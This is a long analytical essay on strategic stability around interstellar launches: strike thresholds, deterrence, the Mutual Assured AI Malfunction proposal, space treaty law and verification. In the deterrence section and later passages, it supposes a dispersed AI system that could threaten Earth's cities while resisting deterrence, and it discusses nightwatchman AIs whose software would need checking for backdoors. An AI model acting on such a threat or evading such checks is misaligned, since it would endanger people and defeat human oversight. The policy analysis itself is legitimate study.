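| Expected loss avoided | 4.8 | 52.8 |
| *C*, cost of war | 30 | 30 |
| Does the strike pass? | No | Yes |

With these values of *q*, *L* and *C*, the rival would need to be more than 50% sure. But the industry would keep growing while the rival waited for two more alarms. If the strike's chance of success fell to 30% by then, the expected loss avoided would be only 26.4, and the strike would fail the test despite the much better evidence.

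If waiting would settle whether the threat is real, and a later strike would still be worthwhile against a real one, the rival should wait when

(1 − *p*)*C* > *p*(*q*₁ − *q*₂)*L*,

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the chances of success now and later. The left side is the expected saving from avoiding a mistaken war, and the right side is what the rival loses because the later strike is less likely to work. For a rival that is 50% sure, waiting is better as long as it reduces the chance of success by less than 30 percentage points.

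The rule is easy to misuse in two ways. One is to count the whole future as *L* when the strike would only delay the builder. Destroying 90% of an industry that doubles monthly delays it by just over three months, which may avoid almost none of the loss. The other is to set *L* so high that the rule justifies a strike on almost any evidence. If the stars are worth a trillion times more than the Earth, even a one-in-a-million suspicion seems to justify a strike.

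But a war could also put that future at risk, for example by destroying civilisation before anyone settled another star. If the war has a probability *w* of causing the same loss *L*, then *C* is at least *wL*. *L* cancels out, and the rival should strike only if *pq* is greater than *w*. In the example above, *pq* is 4.8% after one alarm, so a strike would be a mistake if the war had a 5% chance of ending civilisation, however much the stars are worth.

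### How better detection can cause a strike

Better detection can prevent mistaken attacks, but it can also lead a cautious rival to attack. The next table returns to the example of 1,000 large space projects, of which ten are real launch programmes. It compares two tests that each catch 90% of the real programmes, and two rivals with different thresholds for attacking.

| | Test with 10% false alarms | Test with 0.1% false alarms |
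|---|---|---|
| Rival that strikes if more than 50% sure | No strikes | 10 strikes, about 1 on an innocent project |
| Rival that strikes if more than 5% sure | 108 strikes, 99 on innocent projects | 10 strikes, about 1 on an innocent project |

The better test prevents nearly 100 mistaken attacks by the rival that attacks readily. It also leads the cautious rival, which would otherwise stay at peace, to attack ten times. These attacks would be justified under the strike rule, but each could still start a war. Better telescopes also show the rival where to aim, which raises *q*.

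These numbers leave out the effect on builders. If builders knew about the better test, some of the ten might never start, as Debs and Monteiro's argument implies. Better detection is therefore most useful when builders know about it in advance, and most dangerous when a rival acquires it secretly mid-programme.

### Deterring a state and deterring an AI system

A state that launches probes still has cities on Earth, where its leaders and their families live. A rival with nuclear weapons can threaten those cities without reaching any asteroids. Janne Korhonen's *MAD with aliens* (2013) examines whether deterrence could prevent wars between civilisations and estimates how large a threat it would require. Korhonen starts from a study that treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the country's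 population, so he suggests that a threat to between 1% and 10% of everything a society has may be enough.

Carrying out the threat after a launch would not bring the probes back and would invite an attack on the rival's own cities, so the builder might reasonably doubt that the rival would do it. The threat is easier to believe if the rival ties it to an earlier step that an attack could still reverse, such as building the launcher.

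Deterrence could also fail because the builder might be able to shoot down the rival's missiles. Forethought's November 2026 podcast discusses whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. A builder with enough space-based interceptors could protect its cities while it built its swarm, so a rival might lose its ability to retaliate before deep-space industry had grown large.

An AI system spread across thousands of asteroids would be much harder to deter. It might have no cities, and it could keep copies of itself at every site. Losing 10% of its industry, the top of Korhonen's range, would set it back less than five days if that industry doubled every month, or about eight weeks if it doubled every year. A society cannot replace a tenth of its people so quickly. The AI system might also be able to threaten cities on Earth, while people there had nothing comparable to threaten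 in return.

Deterrence could still work against an AI system in some cases. Early on, the system would need chips and other supplies from Earth, and the company or state that hosted it would have property there. It might also want something that only people on Earth could provide or destroy. Deterrence depends on how much better the system would fare by cooperating than by defying a threat, so a rival could also offer it a guaranteed share of resources. But nobody knows what such a system would want, and a threat based on human fears might not affect it.

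### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal for deterring a race in advanced AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states sabotage any rival project that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world with AI. They would start with spying and covert cyberattacks and could go as far as physical attacks on data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear arrangement in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, but MAIM does not depend on threatening cities.

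Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it acts before a rival's dangerous project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They expect it to give states some years to move to a more stable and verifiable arrangement. A state would have most reason to act if a rival let AI systems carry out all the research on their own successors, because that might quickly give the rival an overwhelming lead.

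Critics have raised several objections, which partly overlap:

- **Observation.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than the proposal assumes.
- **Thresholds.** MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could really prevent progress.
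- **Incentives.** Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assess the proposal for RAND. As Hendrycks and Khoja report, they object that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it might as well continue.
- **Reliability.** Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, written with Oscar Delaney, doubts that MAIM could work as nuclear deterrence has. Hendrycks and Khoja mention retaliation and identifying the attacker among the problems they raise.

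Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor observation and sudden breakthroughs would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. On incentives, they argue that sabotage can still slow a determined state and make it divert resources to defence. These replies are reasonable for a project that others can repeatedly disrupt, but weaker once an attack causes only a short delay.

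The table tests whether the proposal would also work against an industry in space.

| What MAIM relies on | AI data centres | Space industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposed targets** | Large sites that give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground | Launch sites and early factories are exposed, but a mature industry might have thousands of sites |
| **Mild forms of sabotage** | Cyberattacks and interference with chip supplies | The same while the industry depends on Earth, then mainly hacking and physical attacks |
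| **Quick action** | Minutes to hours once a state has prepared | About 15 months to the middle of the asteroid belt |
| **A recognisable trigger** | AI systems taking over AI research | A launcher far too fast for deliveries within the solar system, but nothing equally specific for collectors |
| **Lasting damage** | Replacement chips can take a long time to obtain | A fast-growing industry that makes its own parts could recover in months |

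The logic therefore applies to launch sites, chip supplies and perhaps the first factories, but not to a mature industry. Attacks on early sites might also be easier to contain, because many of the machines would have no people nearby. A rival could first demand an inspection, then cut off chip supplies, and only then disable equipment.

The dangerous period would be the space industry's transition from vulnerable to mature. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile attacks and would become dangerously unstable. A space industry becomes more resistant to sabotage simply by growing. Once mild sabotage no longer worked, the rival would have to either accept the builder's lead or threaten the builder's cities, if it had any. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise think that states with weak AI programmes might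 prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or copying their rivals.

Orbital data centres could weaken the original proposal too. If developers moved advanced AI work onto a million satellites, no single strike could stop it, and an attack on the satellites could fill low orbit with debris that damaged everyone's spacecraft. The satellites would still depend on launch sites and chip factories on Earth, which would remain the better targets.

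### Retaliation that comes late and from elsewhere

An attacker might destroy almost all of a builder's industry near the Sun and still face retaliation from another star decades later. Korhonen's paper is about hostile aliens, but he notes that its arguments also apply to a home world and its colonies.

Korhonen multiplies four probabilities to estimate the chance that an attacker escapes punishment. The attacker must identify all the important targets, hit them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid an attack by third parties. The chance of punishment is

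*P* = 1 − (*P*_identified × *P*_hit × *P*_destroyed × *P*_no third party).

If the attacker is 95% certain of each of the four conditions, it still has an 18.5% chance of being punished. At 90% certainty, the chance rises to 34%. This calculation assumes the conditions are independent, which they might not be, since one intelligence failure could affect several of them.

A strike on a widely spread space industry would be much more likely to fail. If the attacker were 90% certain of each of three conditions but only 50% certain of destroying the industry's ability to recover, it would face a 64% chance of punishment. The main problem is that survivors could rebuild. Korhonen says that 5,000 people could grow back to seven billion in about 700 years, though this requires growth of 2% a year, twice the rate he states. Self-replicating machines could recover far sooner.

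If a builder had already launched probes, they could survive a strike on it and retaliate. If a probe travelled to Proxima Centauri at half the speed of light, spent 20 years building an industry, and sent a weapon back at the same speed, the weapon would arrive about 37 years after the probe's launch. By Korhonen's figures, a one-tonne craft at that speed would release energy equivalent to 3.3 gigatons of TNT on impact, about half the explosive power of all the world's nuclear weapons. Korhonen also estimates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect a large probe travelling at 12% of the speed of light only 12 to 24 hours before it arrived.

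Probes at other stars could serve the same purpose as missile submarines, which can retaliate after an enemy has destroyed everything on land. This gives a builder that fears attack a defensive reason to launch early, and gives its rival the same reason to send a few small probes of its own. The threat of retaliation also makes a strike after the first launch much more dangerous than one before it, which adds to the pressure to strike early.

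There are good reasons to doubt that this threat would deter anyone. Leaders who expect to leave office in five years may care little about an attack 37 years away. In that time, the attacker could build enough industry to detect and destroy incoming craft. Korhonen assumes that no defence is perfect, but that matters much more to people on one planet than to an AI system spread across the solar system. The threat of late retaliation may therefore do more to deter a rival on Earth from attacking a dispersed builder than to deter the builder from attacking Earth.

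### The case for restraint

The first launch may not be decisive, especially if Stone is right that the contests for the Earth and the Sun matter far more than the contest for the galaxy. A strike meant only to prevent it would then risk a world war to avoid a small loss. This argument is weaker against a strike on the collectors, because that could affect the contest for the Sun.

Space may also be large enough to share. One per cent of the Milky Way's stars is at least a billion, far more than a party could use for a very long time. A neighbour with 99 times as much might still seize that share, though it would be safer if developed star systems are as hard to conquer as Stone guesses. The stronger side may also have a reason to share, since in Fearon's model a rising state can avoid an attack by transferring some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers used to compensate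 one another in this way when one of them gained territory. Forethought's podcast raises the possibility that competition in space could shape a "grand bargain" between the United States and China, even if no space race happened.

A strike could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Korhonen recalls that in 1954 a study group for the American military chiefs suggested to President Eisenhower that the United States deliberately bring about a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten America. The reasoning was that a war with some chance each year would happen eventually, and would be worse later. At a constant 2% a year, the chance of war over 50 years is 64%. But if the yearly chance starts at 2% and halves every decade, the chance of war ever happening is only about 33%, while starting a war makes it certain. The United States did not start one,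 and the two countries never fought a nuclear war, but they came close more than once, and this is only one case.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument about superintelligent AI. If a project would give one state a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it succeeds, so a state that races for that advantage should expect an attack. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to race.

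Suppose each side values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman think states could gain this confidence through verification, because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. Verification is harder for a space industry, because the same collectors could serve both customers and a launch programme.

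A rival can also make itself less vulnerable without the other side's agreement. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience in place of an all-out race for advanced AI. In space, this could mean keeping independent launch sites, a reserve of rockets and a modest industry on the Moon. These reduce *L*, the loss that a strike would avoid. If they cut *L* from 100 to 40 in the earlier example, the strike after three alarms would avoid an expected loss of only 21, less than its cost of 30. The rival would have to invest early, because a small industry cannot catch up later with one that doubles every month.

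Restraint is the wrong choice if no settlement the rival could accept would satisfy the builder. Powell uses the 1930s to show that more information does not always lead to peace. Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became increasingly confident that it could not satisfy him, and it went to war that September. A rival that holds back should therefore decide in advance what evidence would change its mind, and make sure it can still act if that evidence arrives.

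## Writing and verifying limits on launches

A rival that holds back will want the builder to accept limits in return, and each will want a way to check on the other. Existing space law offers starting points, though it was not written for interstellar launches. Figures without a named source are simple calculations.

### What space law already requires

The main agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds 118 states. Its text opens UNOOSA's *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, a collection from the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs. Five articles matter most here:

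- **Article II:** No state may appropriate outer space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means.
- **Article VI:** States are responsible for what their companies do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise it.
- **Article IX:** States must show "due regard" for each other's interests. They must consult others before an activity that they have reason to believe could cause harmful interference, and other states may request such talks.
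- **Article XI:** States agree to inform the UN, the public and scientists about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities, as far as is "feasible and practicable".
- **Article XII:** States must open their installations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other parties, on a basis of reciprocity and with reasonable notice.

None of these clearly forbids an interstellar launch. Article II concerns ownership, and a probe could cover a distant planet with factories without anyone claiming to own the planet. A rival could call this appropriation by use, but lawyers already disagree about that argument for asteroid mining. The same dispute would arise over asteroids mined to build a Dyson swarm. The swarm's collectors would orbit in open space, which Article I leaves free for all states to use.

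The other articles have gaps too. A builder that consults its rivals under Article IX may go ahead whatever they reply. Article XII would let rivals visit a mine on an asteroid, but gives them no right to visit free-flying collectors, a launch track in open space or a laser on Earth. Article IV forbids states to station weapons of mass destruction in space, and a launcher that can accelerate a tonne to half the speed of light could be used as such a weapon. But the treaty does not define the term, and the builder would surely deny that it covers the launcher.

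A second treaty, the United Nations' *Convention on registration of objects launched into outer space* (1976), requires states to register whatever they launch "into earth orbit or beyond". They must give the United Nations the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's general function. They send this information only after the launch, as the International Institute of Space Law points out, and "scientific probe" might be enough to describe the function. It is unclear whether the convention covers a collector that machines build in space from asteroid metal. UNOOSA has called for registration to keep pace with space mining and very large constellations.

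Enforcement is weaker still. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that the treaty relies on goodwill and has no mechanism to settle disputes definitively. They think the United States is handing private companies some of its supervisory role under Article VI. They also expect the treaty to favour whoever arrives first, because latecomers must avoid interfering with existing operations. Even so, they consider it "our best option to date".

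A party can also leave the treaty with one year's notice. An industry that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in that year.

### Proposals for consent and supervision

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse propose that missions beyond the solar system should require a high degree of international consensus. They think states might accept this rule without much objection because space lawyers pay little attention to such missions now. They leave open how many states would have to agree. If every state had a veto, one government could block all missions, and a capable builder might ignore the rule. If a bare majority were enough, a rich builder might be able to buy the votes.

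In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill also suggests working with the existing treaty. He recommends building an international understanding that Article II makes it illegal to seize space resources in practice, even without a formal claim, and preparing another way to allocate them in case this understanding breaks down. 80,000 Hours likewise doubts that delay alone will work, because it could require more agreement than is feasible, and suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property and settle disputes.

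*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, goes further. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and delegates later negotiate a treaty on the cosmos. The scenario's supplement on space governance suggests that every probe sent to settle another star might carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stop the colony from seizing others' resources.

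Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops that suggestion. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people and property and does little else. On Earth, a government can punish someone after a crime. Across a galaxy, news of a crime could take tens of thousands of years to arrive, so the enforcer has to be on the spot beforehand. The plan has five main parts:

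1. No probe may leave the solar system without a nightwatchman. This might mean delaying all departures until people have settled its rules.
2. The nightwatchman keeps a decisive advantage over everyone else in the colony, which might require it to monitor new industry and new AI systems.
3. No probe may leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman. Its rules could also forbid wasteful races for territory.
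4. The nightwatchman prevents a short list of extreme harms, such as creating suffering on an astronomical scale or triggering a physical process that could destroy the universe.
5. Legitimate authorities at home can send it new rules.

Forethought admits several drawbacks. A bad set of rules could last indefinitely. If all nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could affect every colony, but using varied designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. The surveillance might have to cover every large industrial facility in a star system, which some people would regard as a serious loss of freedom. Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules.

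The plan also leaves the original problem unsolved for a rival in the solar system, because a nightwatchman can restrain a colony only if the builder installed it, and a builder that launched in secret would leave it out. The rival would therefore still have to inspect probes before they left and check the nightwatchman's software for backdoors.

### Choosing what to limit

Some equipment is much easier to control than the rest. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily observers can distinguish their military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. The second property matters because inspectors of a very common technology may learn many unrelated secrets. States have had the most success in limiting distinctive equipment with few uses, such as long-range ballistic missiles. They have almost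 always failed to limit equipment that looks civilian and has many uses. Vaynman and Volpe call this second category the "dead zone", and it includes space capabilities.

The parts of a launch programme differ on both properties, however, so a treaty could concentrate on the easier ones.

A cap on power is simple to write, since observers could estimate the area of collectors without knowing their purpose, but it is hard to choose the number. A builder needs about 110 gigawatts to launch a 100-kg replicator with a fusion brake every month, which is roughly the power of the orbital computing SpaceX hopes to add each year. A cap below that would ban a business that American regulators have just approved. A cap of 100 terawatts would allow the business, but a builder could still store enough energy to launch a 500-tonne replicator with a fission brake at a tenth of the speed of light every 22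 months. Power caps are therefore better at limiting the build-up than at preventing a launch.

Launchers are a better target, because few customers within the solar system need extreme speeds. A treaty could, for example, limit electromagnetic tracks to 50 kilometres. That is about 340 times the length of the barrel in Sonntag's lunar design, so the limit would not affect ordinary cargo. A probe accelerating at 10,000 times Earth's gravity would leave such a track at about 100 kilometres per second. At a million times Earth's gravity, it would leave at 990 kilometres per second and take about 1,300 years to reach Proxima Centauri.

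Lasers need a different limit because, for a given sail, the final speed rises roughly with the square root of the product of the array's power and width. Halving the speed would mean cutting that product to a quarter. A builder could enlarge an array by adding modules, so the treaty would have to cover neighbouring arrays that can fire together.

Replicators, machines that copy themselves, are the hardest part to limit because they use ordinary robots, furnaces and tools. Their most distinctive component may be the chip factory. A treaty could forbid chip production away from Earth, so that rivals could count the chips going up and cut off the supply if they chose. A builder that agreed would be accepting a permanent weakness in its industry, so it would want something valuable in return.

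A treaty could also regulate departures. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats*, from the disarmament centre VCDNP in Vienna, makes a similar case for banning destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Such tests are observable, so banning them is feasible even though a ban on all space weapons would be hard to verify. The analogy is imperfect because states can respond to an illegal missile test before a war starts, while an illegal interstellar departure is usually irreversible. A rule on departures therefore needs checks at the launcher.

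### Declaring, watching and inspecting

The parties would first declare their mines, factories, collectors and launchers, with the location and power of each, and report any expansion before it began. The main benefit is that an undeclared site would be a violation whatever its purpose, so a rival that found one could act without proving that the builder intended an interstellar launch.

Declarations may also be the easiest step politically. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) summarises a May 2026 meeting of experts on how to verify compliance with Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. Participants widely thought it unrealistic to reopen the treaty. They saw more promise in voluntary declarations and shared practices that could gradually acquire legal force. Some noted that states had already recommended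 such measures, even by consensus, but had not carried them out.

Verifiers would then check the declarations against telescope observations. Only a handful of countries have advanced tracking systems, so a hybrid system combining national, commercial and international data received most of the support at the meeting. This would also help smaller states trust the results. Several participants doubted the value of verification led by the US government, since adversaries would call it rigged.

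Tracking an object does not reveal what is inside it. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a nuclear arms control proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, offers a partial remedy. The United States and Russia would uncover parts of their missiles at agreed times while the other side's satellites passed overhead. A builder could similarly open a launcher's loading area on schedule, which would show how many objects were waiting there, though probably not what they could do.

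That requires someone to look inside before launch. Glaser (2026), in *The Final Frontier*, a presentation on nuclear materials and space, suggests inspecting missions that carry reactors or other nuclear systems before launch, and perhaps afterwards. Glaser argues that new technology could finally let states verify the Outer Space Treaty without intrusive methods. The proposal is brief and concerns nuclear payloads, but launch sites are a sensible place to check any cargo because all of it has to pass through them.

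Researchers have worked out inspections in orbit in more detail. Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, calculates that a detector about the size of a briefcase could identify a thermonuclear weapon from four kilometres away in about a week. It would detect the neutrons that natural radiation around the Earth knocks out of the weapon's uranium. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, proposes sending a weak beam of high-energy light at the satellite and measuring the neutrons that come back. In Huber's simulations, 69 inspector craft could check all 7,852 Starlink satellites in steady operation within five years, with a 90% chance of finding a single warhead.

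Inspecting a random tenth would take about 17 craft. If inspectors check a fraction *f* of the satellites, and each check has a probability *κ* of recognising a forbidden object, the chance of finding at least one of *D* such objects is approximately

*P* = 1 − (1 − *κf*)^*D*.

With *κ* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the chance is 9% for one object, about 37% for five, and 99% for 50. Huber thinks 37% may be enough to deter a violator. By the simple test for secret programmes given earlier, it is enough only if the violator would lose at least 1.7 times as much from discovery as it would gain from success. Random checks would work well against a builder that hid a large batch of probes, but poorly against one that needed only a single replicator.

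These detectors would work on only some interstellar probes. They could reveal the nuclear fuel in a fission brake, but a small replicator with a sail might contain nothing radioactive. Inspectors would have to open it or examine it with X-rays, and then judge whether its machinery could build an industry.

Distance also makes inspection difficult. Huber's inspectors move between satellites that orbit close together, but an inspector would take about 15 months to reach the asteroid belt. A treaty would therefore need inspectors, probably robots, stationed at each major launcher to check everything that went in. Huber notes that earlier nuclear treaties included permanent inspectors at key facilities. The rules would also have to set quotas, notice periods, safe approach distances, conditions for ending a visit early, and a procedure for a second inspection if the first was inconclusive.

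### What follows a breach

Many of the experts in Geneva thought verification would be most valuable as a deterrent, because a state that expects to be caught may never attempt a violation. They added that it works best if the parties have said in advance how they will respond to a violation, such as with consultations, further inspections and publication of the evidence.

Governments may still prefer to do nothing about a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. Inaction could be especially harmful if the builder's industry is growing. An industry that doubled every month would grow about eightfold during a 90-day dispute.

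A treaty could remove that advantage by freezing construction at a disputed site. If inspectors reported an undeclared launcher or a refused visit, the builder would have to stop work there until the parties settled the matter, and other states would suspend chip deliveries if it didn't. The parties would have to agree to this before any dispute, since afterwards the builder would have a strong reason to ask for more time. The freeze would also need a quick appeal process, or a state could use false accusations to delay a rival.

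### What inspectors could give away

Coe and Vaynman (2019) describe a more basic obstacle in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. A state can usually prove that it is not arming by letting others inspect it, but states seldom do so because the inspectors may also learn how to attack them. An agreement must allow enough inspection to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes unsafe. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

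In their model, one state might arm secretly and another watches it. An agreement without inspections can work only if

δ[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ δ*λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that the secret programme succeeds in one period, and *τ* is the chance that the other state's own intelligence detects the programme before it is finished. *S* is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war. *G* is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, *k* is the programme's cost, and *δ* discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

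For illustration, let *S* be 10, *G* 50 and *k* 1, and ignore discounting. If the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding before the other state can respond, a detection chance of 33% is enough. At 20%, the detection chance must be about 88%, and at 25% even certain detection would not be enough. Fast growth and long flight times both raise *λ*, so they can make an agreement impossible however good the telescopes are. The model assumes the watching state never raises a false alarm, which is optimistic for dual-use equipment.

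Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, the inspections never convinced other states that the weapons programmes had ended. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses. Limits on the largest warships worked better because spies could count them without official visits. Most Cold War agreements similarly covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

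The same concern helps explain why the Outer Space Treaty has no verification system. According to Huber, 40% of orbital launch attempts in the year before the treaty opened for signature carried reconnaissance satellites, whose owners did not want foreigners examining them. The share is now about 5%, so inspections at launch sites might expose fewer secrets than they would have then.

Inspector craft could themselves be threatening. In the 1980s, American researchers considered using powerful particle beams to distinguish incoming warheads from decoys, and the same beams could have disabled a satellite within seconds. Huber's beam is far too weak for that, but the inspector craft would come within three kilometres of its target, and sometimes much closer. Danagoulian judges from past encounters that governments tolerate distances of four to ten kilometres. Huber replies that the distance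 should depend on the actual risk of collision. This is sound engineering, but a government might still worry about what a craft one kilometre away could do in a war. Huber suggests letting all parties examine the inspector craft on the ground.

The table applies the trade-off to the possible limits. Its ratings are judgements.

| Limit | Can rivals check it from a distance? | What could inspectors give away? | Would it stop a gram-scale probe? |
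|---|---|---|---|
| Total collector power | Yes, for large installations | Little, since telescopes already show the collectors | No |
| Track length | Yes | Weak points in the track and its power supply | No, if the builder uses a laser |
| Laser power and width | Width yes, power only roughly | Details of the optics, controls and energy store | Probably, if the limit is low |
| Chip factories in space | Partly, by comparing growth with chip deliveries | Valuable industrial secrets | No, if the chips come from Earth |
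| Replicators | No | Almost everything about the builder's manufacturing | Only if inspectors find it |
| Departures without consent | Only if a telescope sees the launch | Cargo and launch schedules | Only with inspectors at every suitable launcher |

Limits on collectors and long tracks largely avoid the trade-off because they resemble the warship limits of the 1920s, but a ban on replicators does not. For launchers, the risk also depends on timing. An early industry has few sites, and a good map of them would help an attacker. Once the industry has thousands of sites, the builder could reveal their locations more safely and may be most willing to accept inspection. But inspection may also be least useful then, because rivals might no longer be able to punish a breach.

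### The gram-scale probe

A replicator weighing a few grams could fit in a pocket, and nobody could search every building and spacecraft for one. Vaynman and Volpe note a similar problem in biotechnology, where some dangerous agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses. A treaty would therefore have to control the laser that launches the probe.

A laser array several kilometres wide is visible to commercial satellites. Inspectors could stay at the site and record every firing. The treaty might also require a two-key lock, so that the array could not track a fast-moving sail at full power unless both the owner and an international body agreed. Checking only cargo entering the site would not be enough, because a satellite already in orbit could release the sail.

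Scientific missions would need an exception, which could depend on whether a probe is able to stop at its destination. The sails proposed for the Proxima swarm would be too fast to stop at Proxima, while starlight could stop the graphene sail only if it arrived at 4.6% of the speed of light or less. A treaty could therefore permit probes that are both very light and very fast, and require full consent for heavier or slower ones. Observers who knew the power of the beam reaching a sail could estimate its mass from how quickly it accelerated. The exception would need regular review in case someone invented a lightweight brake that worked at higher speeds.

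The rule would fail if much smaller launchers were enough. Church estimates that a half-watt laser might launch the lightest microbial probes. If so, a single satellite could launch them, and no practical inspection system would find every such laser. Those microbes could not build mines or factories, so this gap in the rule would matter only if someone learned to make a replicator almost as small. A builder could also put a larger array on the lunar far side or in deep space, where rivals would need the additional telescopes discussed earlier to find it.

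### Why a party with a lead would sign

The best time to agree is before anyone knows who will lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a state might prefer a guaranteed 20% of all resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. This depends on how much it values additional resources. If the value is proportional to the square root of its share, a state with a probability *p* of winning everything would accept any guaranteed share above *p*².

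If two parties have an 80% and a 20% chance of winning, they would accept as little as 64% and 4% of the resources, which leaves 32% to bargain over. If the leader's chance rises to 99%, it will insist on at least 98%. Once it is certain to win, it gains nothing from this bargain. A party that valued every additional star equally would have no reason to accept a share smaller than its chance of winning, except to avoid the losses from a conflict.

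A known leader might still sign for other reasons. Its industry could be vulnerable for years, and a credible limit might persuade rivals not to attack. It would also lose little by waiting if everyone else waited too. At half the speed of light, a probe needs about 200,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a delay of 50 years would add only 0.025% to that time. The leader could use the delay to improve its probes.

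A limit that covered only launches would also let the leader keep building its swarm. If Stone is right that the contest for the galaxy matters very little compared with the contest for the Sun, the leader would give up almost nothing and its rivals would gain almost nothing. The rivals would probably want guaranteed shares of the Sun's energy, or help building their own industries, before giving up the option of a strike.

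How the parties divide the stars could affect their behaviour long before any launch. According to *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, an online critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, the project's space supplement warns that people who expect a division by bargaining power will compete for that power in the meantime. The supplement considers releasing 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. The critique objects that people could sell their claims, so existing wealth would still decide who ended up with the galaxies. It proposes making the claims impossible to sell. Either version would give weaker parties something to lose by breaking the agreement, but a leader that could take the stars anyway would need another reason to respect the claims.

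The commitment problem therefore remains, because a leader may sign sincerely while it is vulnerable and abandon the treaty when it no longer fears an attack. Depending on chips from Earth would delay that moment. A supervising AI inside the leader's own launchers might hold the leader to the agreement for longer if both sides could verify the AI and neither could remove it, but nobody can guarantee those conditions today.

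MacAskill points to Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global satellite communications network, as a model for bringing reluctant states into an agreement. Intelsat began with interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. In a race to build industry, such terms could also favour the leader, because an industry that doubled every year would grow 512-fold in those nine years. An interim limit on launches should therefore stay in force until the parties agree on a replacement. Otherwise, the leader could escape the limit by letting the talks fail.
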